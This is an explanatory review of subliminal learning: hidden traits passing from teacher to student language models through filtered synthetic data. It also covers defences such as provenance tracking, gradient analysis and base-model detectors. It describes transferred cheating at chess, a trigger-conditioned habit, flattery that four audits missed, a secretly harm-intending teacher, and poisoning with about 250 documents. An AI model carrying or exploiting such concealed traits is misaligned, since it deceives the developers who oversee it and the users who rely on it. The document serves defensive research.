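Hadley and Gultepe found some evidence that accidental associations, rather than meaningful ones, carry the trait from teacher to student. They added random noise to a model's parameters and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas the noise should have weakened it if it relied on meaningful associations.

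### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested how much a teacher and student model need to have in common for a trait to pass between them. In the table, a run is successful if the student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparable student of an ordinary teacher did. The last column covers only successful runs, so it understates the differences.

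| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

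Transfer between different models was weak but occurred more often than chance would explain. This is consistent with the proof, which shows that a shared starting point is enough for transfer, not that it is necessary. The starting point in the proof is the set of parameters when the student starts learning from the teacher, and two models with the same random initial weights already have different parameters by the end of pretraining.

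Results with larger models are mixed. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that a skill passed between copies of a Qwen model but not from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from another family. In some earlier experiments, preferences did pass between families through ordinary written answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those answers kept subtle traces of the preference, which the filter had missed but people and language models could often find by reading.

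The risk is therefore greatest when a model writes training text for itself or a closely related model. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages probably carried less of this risk, since a Llama model wrote them for a new model trained from scratch.

A student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain far more information than the text. Tang and colleagues found that, with this kind of training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. A text-only filter would not check those probabilities.

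### Faithful paraphrases

In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested a task much closer to the rewriting that developers do. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase each of 1,000 sentences several times, on subjects such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that another model judged to have changed the original meaning, and any that contained words related to the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

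| Animal | Rise in preference, unrelated sentences | Rise in preference, sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

One of the hostile sentences called dolphins "vicious bullies". A student trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of such sentences still came to prefer dolphins. An uninstructed teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the preference. The researchers checked thousands of the dolphin paraphrases and found only seven that softened the criticism.

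The effect was large for only two of the five animals, and the experiment used one model as both teacher and student. But for those two animals, the student still acquired the trait when the text was checked for meaning, and when the text was chosen to contradict the trait.

### More tasks and more serious traits

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, passed animal preferences between copies of Qwen2.5-7B through eight tasks. One of them, solving mathematics problems, had earlier transmitted misconduct. The other seven were new. In five of these, the teacher model continued lists of names, colours, minerals, chemical elements or musical instruments. In the other two, it summarised news stories or answered common-sense questions.

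Every task transmitted some preferences, but the strength varied widely. News summaries almost always passed on a love of whales but never a love of giraffes. In the two tasks that involved written reasoning, the preference was weak unless the test questions also asked for reasoning, so an ordinary test could have missed it.

Animal preferences are easy to measure but don't matter much. Dubiński and colleagues, who include three of the founding study's authors, tested more complex traits:

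- **A skill:** a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy at counting letters, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.
- **A conditional habit:** a teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, students did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never otherwise.
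- **Cheating:** students of a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. They too had trained only on number sequences.

For the last two results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its choices. Dubiński and colleagues chose artificial tasks, and they present the results as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how often it happens in commercial training.

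The way a developer trains the student also strongly affects how much of a trait transfers. Feng and colleagues trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training updated all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training updated only a very small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory. Penalties that kept the student close to the original model also strengthened transfer, although developers might expect them to prevent it.

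The 3% is not very reassuring, because more data also strengthened transfer. Training all the parameters produced the preference only with far more sequences, and repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

### Tracking and testing the source

Since the text may not reveal the trait, a developer can examine where the text came from. Provenance tracking means recording which model generated each synthetic document, and preferably the model's version and the instructions it was given. If that model is later found to have a serious fault, the developer can remove everything it generated. The records also show whether the generating model and the student model are closely related. If they are, the developer could switch to a generating model from another family, as Reflection did for its research problems.

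Madl and Gisler et al. both suggest provenance as a safeguard, but neither measured how well it works. It also does little for web pages whose authors used AI without saying so. SynthSentry can estimate how much generated text a corpus contains, but it doesn't identify the model that wrote the text.

The developer can also test the writing model directly, which is easier than finding its traits in millions of documents. But someone has to think of the right test, and a trait can affect students more than its strength in the teacher suggests. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with probabilities, teachers with similar preferences passed them on to quite different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed the preference. Teachers trained on first-person documents had a stronger preference than those trained on third-person documents, but passed less of it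 on to the student.

Most methods of blocking transfer work only if the developer knows which trait to block. For example, a developer who knows that the teacher was instructed to love owls can put that instruction into the student's training prompts, much as Anthropic explicitly asked for cheating to limit its wider effects.

### Looking inside a model

Some traits, such as flattery, correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, often called persona vectors. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether a model's activity while reading a dataset reveals a trait hidden in it. They used number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred a particular animal, and found no trace of that preference.

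Gradients, which describe how training on the data would change a model, worked slightly better. When the researchers used steering to give the teacher its preference, the gradients pointed partly towards the preferred animal. This signal was clear in the Gemma model and weaker in the Llama model, but it disappeared in both when the researchers used a written instruction instead. They also knew which animals to look for, and acknowledge that they probably could not have identified the trait otherwise.

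Developers can use Egan and colleagues' method without knowing what the trait is. The researchers had one teacher write datasets for ten tasks, trained a copy of the student on each, and recorded how each copy's parameters changed. A trait should appear in every change to about the same extent, while useful skills vary from task to task. The method therefore favours directions of parameter change with a high ratio of average to variance across tasks.

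Suppose training a model on each of three datasets moves it 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units toward an unwanted trait, and 1, 5 and 9 units toward coding skill. Coding has a larger average than the trait (5 against 1) but also a much larger variance (10.7 against 0.0067). The ratio of average to variance is therefore about 0.5 for coding and 150 for the trait.

To test the method, Egan and colleagues calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. This removed the animal preference and left performance on the task almost unchanged. When they pushed a model several times too far along the direction, it mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let a developer identify the trait. But the calculation always produces a direction, even when there is no trait to find. It also requires several varied datasets from one known teacher, so it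 depends on provenance records.

### Measured detection rates

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model's predictions as a detector. The teacher had a secret instruction to want to harm the user but to act helpfully, and filters removed any answer that seemed harmful or otherwise gave the instruction away. For each remaining answer x, Amram calculated:

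evidence = log p(x | assistant that secretly wants to harm the user) − log p(x | ordinary assistant)

The base model calculates each of the two probabilities after reading a short description of the assistant. One answer provides little evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many answers. If each answer is 1.1 times as likely under the first description as under the second, 30 answers together are about 17 times as likely.

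The table compares this with other methods. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the trait than to one without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amram, base model | Secret wish to harm, from 30 answers | AUC 0.94 |
| Amram, GPT-4.1 asked directly | The same | AUC 0.48 |
| Amram, the teacher's own model asked directly | The same | AUC 0.36 |
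| Madl, first training step | Whether a single-word preference will transfer, in Pythia | AUC 0.94 |
| Madl, first training step | The same, in Qwen | AUC 0.49 |
| Madl, scan of the trained student | Words that have become unusually probable | AUC above 0.99 |

If the scores for both kinds of answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.94 means that a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary batches would catch about 71% of the others. That performance would be poor for filtering a web corpus, where targets are rare and precision would therefore be low, but it is more useful for checking the few models that write a developer's synthetic data.

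Amram's method needs a list of suspected traits. Given six possible instructions, it picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A vague description such as "has a hidden intention" also matched answers from a model openly instructed to love owls, so that description mostly detected any special instruction. All these instructions were in the prompt, and a motive acquired through training may be harder to find.

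Madl's results show that detection depends on the trait. A scan can find a preference for one word because the trained student gives that word too high a probability, but flattery leaves no such sign. Madl trained students on a flattering teacher's probabilities after removing the words that directly expressed agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree with false claims, and four different audits missed it.

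Testing finished models for planted behaviour is also unreliable. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a test given the task to examine detected 61–64 of 108 altered models, depending on the run, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. The complete method, which also had to find the task, identified the correct one for 53–56 of the altered models, but for only 11 or 12 of the 36 with the fewest planted examples.

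### How complete removal must be

Filters usually catch a share of the unwanted documents, but for some patterns the number left behind matters more than the share removed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents that taught models a simple hidden fault. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest model's training data, the planted text made up 0.00016% of the tokens. A hundred documents did not work reliably at any size.

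If someone planted 2,500 such documents, a filter with 90% recall would leave 250, which could be enough, while one with 97% recall would leave 75. If the number planted grew with the corpus, a filter would need ever higher recall to keep the number left below the same limit.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It probably doesn't apply to every unwanted pattern, because the planted documents all taught the same narrow response and ordinary text presumably did little to contradict it. By contrast, toxic output fell gradually as Longpre and colleagues removed more toxic text, and EleutherAI's biology filter worked even though it missed some target documents.

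The amount of teacher output needed to pass on a subliminal trait seems to depend on how the student model learns. Feng and colleagues needed orders of magnitude more number sequences when they trained all the student's parameters than when they trained a very small set of added ones. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. These experiments all trained existing models further on a teacher's output, so they don't show how much of that output would be enough to pass on a trait if it were mixed into a full pretraining corpus.
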